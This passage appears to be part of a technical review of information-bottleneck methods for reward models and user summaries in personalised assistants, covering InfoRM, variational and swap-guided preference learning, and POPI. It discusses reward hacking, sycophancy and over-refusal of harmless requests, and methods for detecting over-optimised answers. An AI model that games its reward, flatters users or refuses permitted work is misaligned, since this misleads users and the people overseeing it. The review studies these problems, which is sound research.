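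Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, found that neither the two phases nor the link to generalisation holds in general. They also rejected the proposal that randomness in the usual training method causes the compression. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, summarise the main counterexample. Networks using the tanh activation function appeared to compress, while networks using ReLU, another common choice, didn't and still generalised well.

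Part of the trouble was measuring I(X; Z). In an ordinary network with continuous inputs, it is either infinite or constant, so it can't fall during training. Researchers obtained finite numbers by sorting the activations into bins. Because tanh squeezes large values towards −1 and 1, more of them land in the same bins as training proceeds. The estimate then drops, although the network has lost no information in the strict sense. Westphal and colleagues propose a different measure of information, which does show compression for all five activation functions they tried, but it changes what "compression" means.

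Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by using networks whose neurons output only 0 or 1. They also mostly used layers narrow enough to measure, which means about ten neurons with 10,000 test images. Most of their 375 networks compressed, typically by a quarter or more from the peak. One that classified handwritten digits ended up with little more than log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, which suggests about one pattern per digit. That is close to a minimal sufficient summary, even though the training objective did not explicitly penalize information.

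But more compressed networks weren't reliably more accurate. The rank correlation between information and accuracy ranged from −0.76, where the more compressed networks did better, to +0.86, where they did worse. A layer can compress by losing noise or by losing information the task needs. Similarly, in *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning*, Adilova, Petzka and colleagues (2026) studied about 500 networks and found that low mutual information didn't reliably mean that examples of the same class clustered tightly. Changing the training settings could reverse the relationship. They suspect that generalisation influences both kinds of compression rather than resulting from them.

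The best recent evidence for Tishby's view comes from language models. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) followed an open model with 7 billion parameters through its initial training. Its representations first gained information and then slowly compressed, approaching the theoretical limit for predicting the next piece of text. Models closer to the limit tended to do better on six benchmarks. But this is a correlation across models that differ in many other ways, and the estimator is a smoothed version of binning, so it may share some of binning's faults.

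Compression during training is common, but networks can generalise without it and can compress while generalising badly, as *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) also notes. Developers therefore can't assume that a smaller user summary will predict better. They also can't assume that a large user vector will happen to retain facts about welfare, because some networks keep little more than their task requires even when they aren't trained to compress.

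### Features that an optimiser can exploit

Training an assistant against a reward model amounts to searching for answers that score highly. Suppose longer answers in the preference data were better on average because they contained more useful detail. If the reward model rewards length, the assistant learns to pad its answers. This doesn't happen if the representation that the reward model scores contains no information about length, because padding then doesn't raise the score.

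The bottleneck objective can remove such features because it penalizes every bit in the summary. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) gives the usual argument that compression tends to make a model ignore factors that carry no information about the target, or that add none once another variable is known. If annotators care only about useful detail, length is such a factor, because it doesn't help predict their choices once the model has measured the detail.

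This argument has a gap, because spurious features often take few bits to encode. Suppose a flag for length takes 1 bit and provides 0.1 bits about choices, while a measure of useful detail takes 10 bits and provides 0.5. If the only other option is an empty summary, the empty one scores best for β below 10, the length flag for β between 10 and 22.5, and the measure of detail only above that. Tightening the bottleneck can therefore replace the real reason for a choice with the spurious one. And if annotators simply like long answers, length does predict their choices, and no sufficient summary can leave it out.

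Even when compression removes trivial facts about users, it can't selectively keep important facts that are equally unhelpful for predicting choices. Suppose that one user in a hundred never types capital letters, one in a hundred is allergic to penicillin, and neither fact is related to which answers these users pick. If we swap the two facts throughout the data, the bottleneck objective gives the corresponding summaries the same values, because it depends only on how common each history is and which choices go with it. The objective therefore doesn't favor dropping the typing habit over dropping the allergy. The same holds if both facts have an equally small effect on choices, since any β low enough to remove one will remove the other. Distinguishing them requires information beyond the present choice data, such as a label for welfare or comparisons in which the allergy affects the choice.

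A language model that writes profiles may still treat the two facts differently, because its earlier training included plenty of text on why allergies matter. But training on choices does nothing to reinforce this tendency.

### Domain feature collapse

Compression is especially likely to remove features that would show that a situation is unfamiliar. For example, a classifier that sorts X-rays by disease is trained only on X-rays, so the features that mark an image as an X-ray don't help it tell one disease from another. Without those features, it may confidently assign a disease to an image that isn't an X-ray, such as a photograph of a cat.

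Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, prove a version of this. They divide the input into class features and domain features, x_d, and assume that the two are independent. When all the training data come from one domain, any summary z that is sufficient for the class and minimises the bottleneck objective has

I(x_d; z) = 0

Given the independence assumption, this follows from the definition of a minimal summary, because each bit of information about the domain makes the summary larger without improving its predictions. It is more informative to ask how far real networks behave this way.

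The experiments set detectors for unfamiliar inputs to a true-positive rate of 95% and measure their false-positive rate. Lower is better, and a detector with no information would score 95%. Networks trained on medical images scored 53% when the unfamiliar inputs were handwritten digits, which a person could easily tell apart from medical images. A network that had first learned from varied images still scored 38.9% on inputs from other domains after fine-tuning on a single domain. These rates are poor but well below 95%, so the networks had lost only some of their domain information.

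Pre-trained features without fine-tuning did well on other domains, scoring 0.9%, but badly on unfamiliar classes within the domain, scoring 79.7%. Yang, Kar and colleagues therefore use both sets of features. Their system first uses the pre-trained features to check whether an input belongs to the domain, and only then uses the features trained for the task.

For a user summary, the equivalent of an unfamiliar domain might be a change in the user's circumstances. If the preference data come almost entirely from people asking everyday questions on ordinary days, signs of a crisis are rare and help very little to predict choices. The summary could then lack the features that would show that the user's situation has changed and that the assistant should stop relying on its usual predictions. This extrapolates a long way from images. The independence assumption is also doubtful for people, because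 distress probably affects what they choose, so a summary might keep some trace of it.

### Contradictory choices

A group's preferences can be contradictory even when each member's are not. Suppose three annotators rank three answers, one in the order A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle, and a reward model can't reproduce it. In the Bradley-Terry model, a win rate of 2/3 requires a score gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The three gaps around the cycle would have to add up to 3 ln 2, but the gaps between three scores always add up to zero around a cycle.

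Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use three answers with these win rates to study how much detail about answers a reward model should have. In their set-up, an embedding φ turns each answer into a list of numbers, and the reward model scores the list, so answers with the same numbers get the same score. Let p be the true win rate of one answer over another among all annotators pooled together. Let p_φ be the average win rate after merging the answers that φ doesn't distinguish, and let q be the win rate that the scores predict. The excess loss, which is the loss beyond that of a predictor that knows every p, splits exactly into two parts:

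excess loss = E[ D(p ‖ p_φ) ] + E[ D(p_φ ‖ q) ]

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence again, and E is an average over prompts and pairs of answers. The first part, the embedding loss, comes from merging answers that people judge differently. The second part, the agreement cost, is the mismatch between the merged win rates and the scores. Even the best scores leave some agreement cost if the merged win rates contain cycles.

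In the example, suppose φ merges A and C. Every merged win rate is then 1/2, and equal scores fit these rates perfectly, so all the excess loss is embedding loss. If φ separates the three answers, the embedding loss disappears. But because of the cycle, equal scores are still the best available, so all the excess loss is now agreement cost.

The paper also proves a lower bound, for scores no more extreme than the merged win rates warrant:

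excess loss ≥ 2 E[ (p − p_φ)² ] + (ℓ² / 2) P

The first term is twice the average squared error that merging introduces into the win rates. P is a weighted probability that three randomly drawn answers form a cycle in which each beats the next with a probability of at least 1/2 + δ. Here δ can be any number between 0 and 1/2, and ℓ = ln((1 + 2δ) / (1 − 2δ)) is the score gap that corresponds to a win rate of 1/2 + δ. If every larger embedding preserves the distinctions made by the smaller ones, the first term can only fall as the embedding grows. For cycles, Dong, Yu and Poupart prove only that a lower bound on P rises with the embedding's size, so P itself might not rise.

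The paper tests the split on joke ratings (Jester), people's rankings of kinds of sushi (Sushi) and human judgements of chatbot answers (MT-Bench). In all three, larger embeddings had a lower embedding loss and a higher agreement cost. The total was often lowest at an intermediate size on Jester and Sushi. For MT-Bench, the paper concludes only that the total "may be" lowest at an intermediate size.

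Adding detail to an embedding never raises the lowest loss a reward model can achieve when fitting preferences, because the model can still give the same scores as it would without that detail. In the three-answer example, the lowest total loss is about 0.057 nats per comparison of two different answers with either embedding, because separating the answers only moves the loss from one part of the formula to the other.

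Where an intermediate size came out best, something besides cycles must be the cause, perhaps incomplete fitting or larger embeddings that didn't preserve every distinction made by smaller ones. The paper also tests direct preference optimisation, which trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model, but that test took its scores from a fixed assistant and didn't refit them for each size. Intermediate sizes may well be best in practice, since real training is never perfect. Training the embedding and the scores together doesn't reliably find the best size either. In simulations of this over ten rounds, the total loss increased.

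Dong, Yu and Poupart compress answers, not user histories, and they pool the annotators. For user summaries, the argument from contradictions counts against compression. Each of the three annotators in the cycle is consistent, so a reward model that can distinguish them can fit them all, but a user summary that merges them recreates the cycle. In the paper's model, each annotator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so a sufficiently detailed user summary could reduce the loss in agreement to zero. Real people do contradict themselves, and treating someone's choices on different days as one set of tastes may smooth out some of those contradictions, but this gain again comes from having limited data, not from removing cycles.

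The embedding loss does carry over. Suppose φ gives the same representation to two similar answers, only one of which asks about allergies. No reward model built on φ can then prefer the answer that asks, even if the user summary mentions a penicillin allergy. An assistant can therefore lose a fact about the user's welfare through its representation of answers as well as through its representation of the user.

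### How much a choice can convey

All these arguments start from the recorded choice. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, looks one step earlier, at how much of what people want gets into their feedback in the first place. Cao models feedback as a chain:

U → H → Y

U is what the person truly wants, H is the judgement they form, and Y is the feedback they give. Limited attention restricts how much information passes from U to H, and limited means of expression restrict how much passes from H to Y. Y therefore can't carry more information about U than the smaller of these two capacities.

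Suppose U is equally likely to be any of M possibilities, each with its own right action. The right action has a loss of at most ε, and any other has a loss of at least ε + Δ. If C is the capacity in bits, the average loss R satisfies

R ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M)

whenever the right-hand side is positive. With 1,024 possibilities, a capacity of 3 bits, and a loss of 0 for the right action and 1 for a wrong one, the average loss is at least 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The number of training examples doesn't appear in the formula. Cao concludes that more labels alone can't lower this floor.

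That conclusion needs qualifying for personal assistants, because C limits only what one piece of feedback conveys about one target. An assistant with a long history has many choices by the same person. If those choices depend on the fact in question, together they can convey much more about it than any one of them.

Besides the floor, Cao gives an upper bound on the loss that depends on the same capacity C. The upper bound is of limited use because its capacity term grows in proportion to the number of examples, so the bound doesn't tighten as data accumulate. For losses between 0 and 1, substituting this term makes the bound vacuous once C reaches 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits.

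Cao argues that once a model has learned all the useful signal in the feedback, it can reduce its training loss further only by fitting regularities that have nothing to do with what people want, such as a weakness for flattery. Cao suggests that this could explain sycophancy, where models tell users what they want to hear, and reward hacking, where they earn high scores without doing what the scores were meant to measure. The paper doesn't measure any real person's capacity, so this remains a hypothesis. If it is right, a developer who has only choices to learn from has a good reason to keep the model's representations small. A small representation still can't supply information that was missing from the choices, so the developer would have to get that another way, such as by asking the user.

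## Experiments with compressed reward models and user vectors

Researchers have built information bottlenecks into working reward models, mostly to compress the answers that the model scores. They have used nearly the same mathematics to compress a user's past choices into a vector. The compressed reward models have done well in most tests, but results for user vectors are mixed. Few of these experiments examined what the compressed representations retain besides preferences.

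### How InfoRM compresses an answer

An ordinary reward model computes a score directly from its internal representation of a prompt and an answer. *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang et al., 2024) adds a narrow stage before the score. For each answer, the language model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for every number in a short list. The model draws each number from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and a small network computes the score from the draws.

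Training rewards the model for predicting which answer people chose, and charges it whenever a number differs from pure noise. The charge for one number is

½ (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²) nats

A number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every answer carries no information and costs nothing. A mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 costs about 3.8 nats. Training maximises the average of

log P(chosen answer beats rejected answer) − β × (total charge for both answers)

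so a number that doesn't help to predict choices drifts towards pure noise.

In these papers, a larger β means more compression, the reverse of the convention in Tishby's formula. One can convert between the two. The charge is a computable upper limit on the information in the numbers, and the quantity that Miao and colleagues set out to maximise is

I(Z; Y) − β I(X; Z | Y)

where X is now the pair of answers and Z the compressed numbers. The second term is the irrelevant information from the generalisation bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues. It equals I(X; Z) − I(Z; Y), so a given β here acts like 1 + 1/β in Tishby's formula. For example, 0.1 here acts like 11 there. In the betting app, 11 was enough to separate fans from bettors, but far short of the 213 needed to separate keen bettors from problem gamblers who clicked slightly more often.

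InfoRM compresses only answers and keeps no record of the user.

### Gains over a standard reward model

If an assistant trains against a reward model for too long, its scores can keep rising while its answers get worse, which is called reward hacking or over-optimisation. Observing this requires knowing how good the answers really are, so the 2024 experiments used a large reward model in place of the human judge. The large model labelled pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from those labels, and an assistant then trained against the smaller models. With a standard reward model, the smaller model's scores kept rising while the large model's eventually fell, whereas with InfoRM both kept rising. The experimenters also reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. This made the standard model much less stable but did not have this effect on InfoRM.

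*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) extended the tests to four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the answers of assistants trained against different reward models. Assistants trained against InfoRM won 41% to 76% of their comparisons with assistants trained against a standard reward model, lost 5% to 20%, and tied the rest.

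It had a harder time against a standard reward model combined with the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving the assistant's word probabilities far from where they started. On prompts about helpfulness, InfoRM still won 62% to 71% of comparisons. On prompts that test harmlessness, the two were close:

| Language model | InfoRM against standard model: won / lost | InfoRM against standard model with safeguard: won / lost |
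|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 63.6% / 7.6% | 34.9% / 28.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 68.6% / 9.5% | 37.6% / 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.7% / 5.9% | 29.7% / 37.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.2% / 6.5% | 25.1% / 27.3% |

With the last two language models, InfoRM lost more often than it won. The 2025 paper acknowledges that some reward hacking remained on these prompts. So the bottleneck was weakest on safety, though it still did far better there than no protection.

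Assistants trained with InfoRM wrote substantially shorter answers and refused harmless requests less often. Miao and colleagues take this as evidence that the bottleneck filters out features such as length. But the compressed numbers might still contain information about length, with the scoring network giving it less weight.

### Detecting over-optimisation

The compressed numbers can also reveal over-optimisation while it is happening. The 2025 method first records the numbers for answers that the assistant wrote before reinforcement learning. It then measures how far each new answer z lies from them:

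distance = √( (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ) )

Here μ is the average of the earlier answers and C is their covariance matrix, which describes how they vary. This is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where the earlier answers varied little. The method flags an answer if fewer than 1% of ordinary answers would lie that far from the average, and the share of flagged answers indicates how serious the problem is.

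To check this, Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to identify hacked answers by signs such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. Across four language models and fifteen data sets, these answers lay much further out in InfoRM's representation than the others did. In a standard reward model's representation, outliers weren't a reliable sign of hacking. The researchers then reduced each answer's reward during training in proportion to its distance. With this penalty, InfoRM won more often than it lost on harmlessness prompts with all four language models, even against the standard model with the safeguard.

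This seems to contradict the finding about X-rays and cats, where compression removed the features that would have shown that an input was unfamiliar. The likely explanation is that hacked answers are extreme in the features that raise the score, which are the ones a bottleneck keeps. An answer that was unusual in ways unrelated to people's choices could still look ordinary. This suggests that a compressed record of a user might show unusual tastes but not show that the user is in crisis.

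### Features before and after the bottleneck

In *Compression at a Cost* (2026), Liu and Shukla used sparse autoencoders to examine the features inside a reward model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a much longer list of numbers, called features, only a few of which are nonzero at once. A person can often say what a feature responds to.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) show how this works on a standard reward model. They ranked their autoencoder's 16,384 features by how differently they responded to chosen and rejected answers in safety data, and asked GPT-4o to rate the top ones for relevance to safety. The highest-ranked feature responded to content that engages in or promotes harm. They then used 32 such features to find the comparisons with the strongest safety signal, and reversed the labels on a small share of them. A reward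 model trained on the altered data did substantially worse on safety and about as well on chat, so the features had identified comparisons that affect what the model learns about safety.

Liu and Shukla trained autoencoders on the representations just before and just after a bottleneck in reward models that had learned from choices about safety, and repeated this at several strengths of compression. Spurious structures disappeared entirely after the bottleneck, but safety-relevant features also became weaker. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better of two answers higher, a standard reward model averaged higher than the best compressed one.

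The weakening is surprising because safety features help to predict choices about safety, so training should favour keeping them. But weaker features don't necessarily mean worse judgements about safety, because predicting a choice may only require recording that an answer is dangerous, not whether the danger is a drug or a weapon. A bottleneck that merged those features would appear to have weakened them. Two separately trained autoencoders can also divide the same information differently, so a feature missing from the second autoencoder's list may still be partly present in the bottleneck's output.

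The RewardBench result conflicts with the 2025 InfoRM paper, in which the bottleneck raised accuracy on that benchmark by 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points. Differences in training data may explain the conflict. Miao and colleagues trained on choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, while Liu and Shukla trained only on choices about safety. RewardBench also covers chat and reasoning, and features for judging a chat or a proof do little to predict choices about safety, so a bottleneck is likely to discard them. Liu and Shukla describe their compressed models as "hyper-specialized safety auditors". If this explanation is right, compression lowers accuracy on whatever the training choices didn't cover, as the theory predicts. An experiment that changed only the training data could test this.

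Benchmark accuracy can also hide a loss. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) uses "compression" differently, to mean that a reward model's scores bunch together. Further training shrank the spread of scores by a factor of three to six on every part of RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, even when the training data were harmless examples of medical politeness. Overall accuracy fell by less than 5.5 points, because it depends only on which answer scores highest, not by how much. Safety features could similarly weaken considerably before a reward model started to pick the wrong answers.

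### User vectors that reward models ignore

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies a bottleneck to information about the user. An encoder reads a user's recorded comparisons and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each number in a user vector. The reward model receives a vector sampled from these distributions, along with the prompt and the answer. Training penalizes information in the vector in the same way that InfoRM penalizes information about an answer.

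If the encoder's vector is the same pure noise for every user, the penalty falls to zero, but the reward model learns to ignore the vector and everyone gets the same scores again. This is called posterior collapse. In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that it happens often in variational preference learning.

The researchers tested for collapse by creating an opposite for each user, swapping the answers the user had chosen with those the user had rejected. A collapsed model gave both users the same vector, while a working model gave them vectors whose means had opposite signs but whose standard deviations were the same.

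Their remedy, swap-guided preference learning, trains the encoder to produce this mirror image. It adds a loss that is lowest when the two means point in opposite directions and the logarithms of the two variances point in the same direction. It also gives the vector a more flexible distribution, and lets the reward model rely on the vector more when it carries a strong signal. The hardest test used simulated users who each cared about one of four things: helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. The table shows how often each method predicted their choices, and what share of the vector's numbers varied from user to user:

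| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: accuracy | Numbers that vary | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Numbers that vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No user information | 57.1% | – | 57.4% | – |
| Variational preference learning | 57.0% | 0% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Swap-guided preference learning | 61.6% | 82% | 62.2% | 96% |

Too much compression can't fully explain the collapse. On an easier test with two kinds of user, variational preference learning collapsed at the lowest β and recovered when β was ten times higher. Kim and Kim attribute the collapse to noisy choices and to reward models that can already predict well enough from the text of the answers. Even when the vector didn't collapse, it wasn't necessarily useful. At the middle β on the easier test, about 90% of the numbers in the vector varied between users, but accuracy was only about 0.1 points higher than with no user information.

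The remedy helps the vector record preferences, but not necessarily anything else about the user. Suppose one of the user's prompts mentions her penicillin allergy. Her invented opposite has the same prompts, so both mention the allergy. If the encoder recorded it in the means, the two users' means would no longer be exact opposites, and the added loss would rise. The encoder could still record the allergy in the standard deviations, which are supposed to be the same for both users.

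Both methods did poorly in a later comparison with smaller language models. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested them on three sets of simulated users, using models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Swap-guided vectors improved accuracy by only 0.2 to 2.8 points over a model with no user information. The smaller models may be part of the reason.

Giving the reward model the user's past comparisons as text didn't solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues reversed the labels in that history to describe a user with the opposite tastes, and 86% of the originally correct predictions stayed the same. The model was using the history, since including it raised accuracy on one training set from 48% to 97%. But it seems to have relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked, and its accuracy on new comparisons was only 53%.

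Their own method reached 75% on the same test by storing the history in a small set of weights. For each past comparison, it adds to the weights

η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

where k⁺ and k⁻ represent the chosen and the rejected answer, each read together with the prompt, v is a direction associated with high scores, and η sets the size of the step. Within a layer, the record of a user is therefore a running total of differences between chosen and rejected answers. Anything that the two representations have in common cancels out. If the user mentions her allergy in the prompt and it affects both representations equally, it leaves no trace in the total. Wang and colleagues didn't test for this, but it follows from the formula. Here the loss comes from the way the method adds up comparisons, with no penalty on information.

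### Personalised reward models and safety

User vectors can work well when there is enough data for each user. Dong and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on three data sets, and the most accurate method learned a vector for each user's ID. It did up to 6% better than training a separate reward model for each person, because it could also learn from other users. The users in the data sets, some of them simulated, had each supplied thousands of comparisons, whereas variational preference learning tries to infer a vector from a few.

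The vectors were worse at representing an unusual simulated user, who agreed with the majority on only 33% of comparisons. A separate reward model captured this user's preferences, but the vector method captured them only partly. The vectors therefore lost some of the preference information that training was supposed to preserve.

Dong and colleagues also measured the "personalization tax". They took a reward model that was already good at safety and reasoning and trained it further on one user's choices at a time. On two of the three data sets, the model got better at predicting those choices but did up to 20% worse on the safety and reasoning parts of RewardBench. On the third, where the users mostly agreed with one another, performance hardly changed.

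This test is relevant to user vectors by analogy at most, because it fine-tuned a whole reward model for each user and didn't compress anyone's history. It does show that learning to predict a person's choices can damage abilities the model doesn't need for those predictions. The two data sets with large declines used simulated users with deliberately varied tastes, so the decline for real users might be smaller.

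### Personal attributes that survive training

There is good evidence that training on one target doesn't remove everything else. Song and Shmatikov (2020), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, showed that networks trained for a narrow task often learn to recognise personal attributes unrelated to it. For example, a network trained only to classify faces by gender also learned to distinguish individual people and races, including races absent from its training data. They call this overlearning, and found that for some tasks, trying to censor the unwanted attributes didn't prevent it.

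Bose and Hamilton (2019) found something similar in recommender systems. In *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, they learned vectors for users from their film ratings. A classifier could then predict users' gender and age from the vectors better than chance, though the system had not been trained to predict either.

The face classifier is the stronger evidence. Men and women differ on average in the films they watch, so even a minimal summary of film preferences would contain some information about gender. Race is much less useful for telling men from women, so a minimal summary of gender should discard most information about race, but the network didn't discard it. Reward models have even more such information to retain, because they usually start as language models that have already learned a vast number of features from ordinary text.

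An ordinary user vector may well retain the penicillin allergy too, if the encoder has seen it. But accuracy somewhat better than chance, as with gender, would be useless for detecting an allergy, where missing one user in ten could be dangerous. To test whether the vectors retain allergies, a developer would also need a set of users whose allergies were already known.

### What an explicit bottleneck changes

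If one number in a user vector records the allergy, but the allergy doesn't affect the recorded choices, a bottleneck with any β above zero pushes that number towards noise, with a strength that depends on β. Suppose the number has a standard deviation of 1 for everyone, a mean of 5 for the 1% of users who are allergic, and a mean of 0 for the rest. A single draw then identifies about 94% of allergic users with few false alarms. Before weighting by β, the penalty is 12.5 nats for each allergic user and zero for everyone else, or 0.125 nats on average. At the middle β that Kim and Kim used, 0.000003, the weighted average is less than a millionth of a nat. Training might well end before such a weak push had any effect.

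At that β, a few relevant choices would also be enough to keep the allergy in the user vector. Recording the allergy gains up to ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on a comparison where the model would otherwise have to guess. Variational preference learning averages this gain over all of a user's comparisons, and one such comparison in ten thousand would still outweigh the penalty. At a β of 0.1, the penalty for an allergic user is 1.25 nats, which is more than the 0.69 that could be gained even if the allergy decided every comparison. Adding questions about antibiotics to the training data could then never make it worthwhile to record the allergy this clearly.

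## Experiments with written user summaries trained on preferences

A written summary can record a penicillin allergy in three or four words, but whether it does depends on how developers train the model that writes it. Four groups have published experiments using much the same method.

A language model, the writer, reads a user's history and writes a summary. A second model, the reader, sees the summary but not the history, and predicts something the user did, such as which of two answers she picked. The writer's reward depends on how well the prediction matches what she did. Training then makes the writer more likely to produce summaries like the successful ones.

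Typically the writer produces several summaries of the same history, and the program compares their rewards. Suppose one summary is "likes short answers", and the reader then gives the user's actual choice a probability of 0.9. The reward is ln 0.9, or −0.11. With another summary, "likes cats", the reader gives that choice a probability of only 0.5, so the reward is −0.69. The program therefore makes the writer more likely to produce the first summary. Adding "allergic to penicillin" to the first summary leaves its reward at −0.11 if the choice had nothing to do with antibiotics.

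The four systems differ mainly in what the reader predicts. *RLPF* (Wu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, summarises people's histories with films, books and local businesses. *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of a 2025 paper by the same team, describes PLUS. *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Amazon's system. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn uses such summaries in its job search.

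| System | What the reader predicts | Reader during training | Limit on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPF | The next film, book or place, out of four options | Frozen | Reward for brevity |
| PLUS | Which of two answers the user chose | Trained with the writer | Prompt asks for under 50 words |
| POPI | Which of two answers the user chose | Frozen | None |
| LinkedIn | Whether the user applies for a job, or how she would rank five jobs | Frozen | Penalty above 150 tokens |

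### What POPI's loss contains

POPI's reader is the assistant itself. For each recorded choice, the program computes a margin: the log-probability of the assistant writing the chosen answer, minus that of it writing the rejected one. It does this with the summary in the prompt and again without it, and predicts

P(user picks a over b) = σ( k × (margin with summary − margin without) )

where k is a constant. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that this gives to the user's actual choice.

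Chen and colleagues show what minimising this loss achieves. Let p be the true probability of a choice y after prompt q, and let p̂ be the assistant's prediction. Then

−log p̂(y|q,z) = log [ p(y|q,z) / p̂(y|q,z) ] − log p(y|q) − log [ p(y|q,z) / p(y|q) ]

because everything on the right except p̂ cancels. Averaging over users, prompts and choices gives

loss = E[ D( p(y|q,z) ‖ p̂(y|q,z) ) ] + H(Y | Q) − I(Y; Z | Q)

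The first term is the generator error, which measures how far the assistant's predictions fall short of the best possible with that summary. The second is the uncertainty about choices given only the prompt, and training can't change it. The third is the informativeness of the summary, which measures how much it helps predict the choice beyond what the prompt provides.

In the earlier example, one user favours short answers and the other long ones, each nine times in ten. Without a summary, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about a choice. A summary that identifies the user removes 0.53 bits of it. If the assistant reads that summary and predicts 70% where it should predict 90%, the generator error is 0.17 bits, and the loss is 0.17 + 1 − 0.53 = 0.64 bits. Adding "allergic to penicillin" to one of the summaries changes none of these numbers unless it worsens the assistant's predictions. The loss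 rewards information about a user's welfare only where that information also helps to predict a choice.

Even then, the writer is rewarded only for information that the frozen assistant can use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the writer may leave out information the assistant has trouble using. Suppose the training data did include questions about antibiotics, and users allergic to penicillin avoided amoxicillin. If the assistant was a small model that didn't connect amoxicillin with penicillin, mentioning the allergy still wouldn't increase the writer's reward.

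The full objective also penalizes the writer for drifting away from how the untrained model writes. If the penalty has weight α, the ideal writer multiplies the untrained model's probability of each summary by exp(−loss / α), up to a constant. It therefore includes a sentence that has no effect on the loss about as often as the untrained model did. An untrained model may well mention an allergy, so the penalty might help keep the allergy in the summary.

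But α was only 0.00002 in the main experiment. If a sentence raised the loss by 0.0001 nats, its odds of inclusion would fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. With k at 0.01, a sentence raises the loss by that much if it makes the chosen answer just 2% less likely relative to the rejected one. Real training stops well short of the ideal, so the true effect is probably smaller. Still, the penalty does very little to keep a fact in the summary if it raises the loss even slightly.

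### Summaries that shrank and summaries that grew

The main experiment used ELIX, a set of science questions with simulated users at five levels of education. Each user's history was four past choices between answers, about 3,175 tokens in total. The writer's summaries were roughly 400 to 700 tokens long before training and about 50 afterwards, though the objective did not penalise length.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the writer had little incentive to keep material that didn't help predict preferences. That seems right, but it can't be the whole explanation. Most likely, the extra text also made the assistant's predictions worse. If the assistant had ignored it, keeping it would have done no harm, and the penalty for drifting would, if anything, have kept the summaries long.

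Preference training doesn't always shorten summaries. LinkedIn's summaries grew longer and longer during training, apparently because a longer summary was more likely to contain something that raised the reward. Arora and colleagues slowed the growth by asking for two or three sentences. They also subtracted a penalty from the reward, proportional to the square of the number of tokens over 150, which held summaries at around 150 tokens. At 250 tokens the penalty is 0.1, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct prediction.

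Halving the weight of POPI's drift penalty lengthened its summaries from 53 tokens to 198 but barely changed their accuracy at predicting choices (from 71.5% to 71.7%). The preference objective therefore left much of the longer summaries' content undetermined.

### When the summaries helped

Chen and colleagues tested whether the summaries improved answers by giving GPT-4o a description of each simulated user and asking which of two answers suited that user better. The assistant, a frozen model with 3 billion parameters, wrote one answer with information about the user and one without it, so a win rate of 50% means no gain.

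| What the assistant saw | ELIX: tokens | Win rate | Review: win rate | Roleplay: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 3,175 | 49.3% | 53.5% | 35.3% |
| Untrained summary | 536 | 47.4% | 57.7% | 39.4% |
| Trained summary | 53 | 63.8% | 81.0% | 55.4% |

In Review, users differ in whether they like positive or negative reviews and in how concise they want them. In Roleplay, the users have detailed invented biographies.

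The gain on ELIX didn't come from brevity alone. When Chen and colleagues told the untrained writer to be brief, its summaries averaged 79 tokens and the win rate was 47.5%, almost the same as with its long ones. So the trained summaries must have contained something more useful to the assistant.

An ideal assistant would do at least as well with the raw history as with a summary, so the table shows how badly this small model used 3,000 tokens of examples. Training the assistant as well changed the gap between summaries and raw history differently on each dataset. On Review, the gap closed. The win rate with raw history rose to 89.5%, against 88.1% for an assistant trained on POPI's summaries, a difference well within the margin of error. On ELIX, the gap narrowed, but summaries still did better, with a win rate of 64.0% against 56.1%. On Roleplay, the gap widened, and the win rate was 70.1%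 with summaries and 38.7% with raw history.

The summaries did less well on AlignX, a collection of forum discussions. With a frozen assistant, they raised accuracy at predicting choices from 50% to between 50.2% and 60.4%, depending on the kind of user information. Once the assistant was trained on the data, it predicted choices more accurately from the raw information than from the summaries on all four tests, for example 74.6% against 71.1% on the mixed one. Chen and colleagues think the writer had discarded details that a trained assistant could use but the frozen one couldn't. If so, the summaries lost information about preferences even though their training rewarded keeping it.

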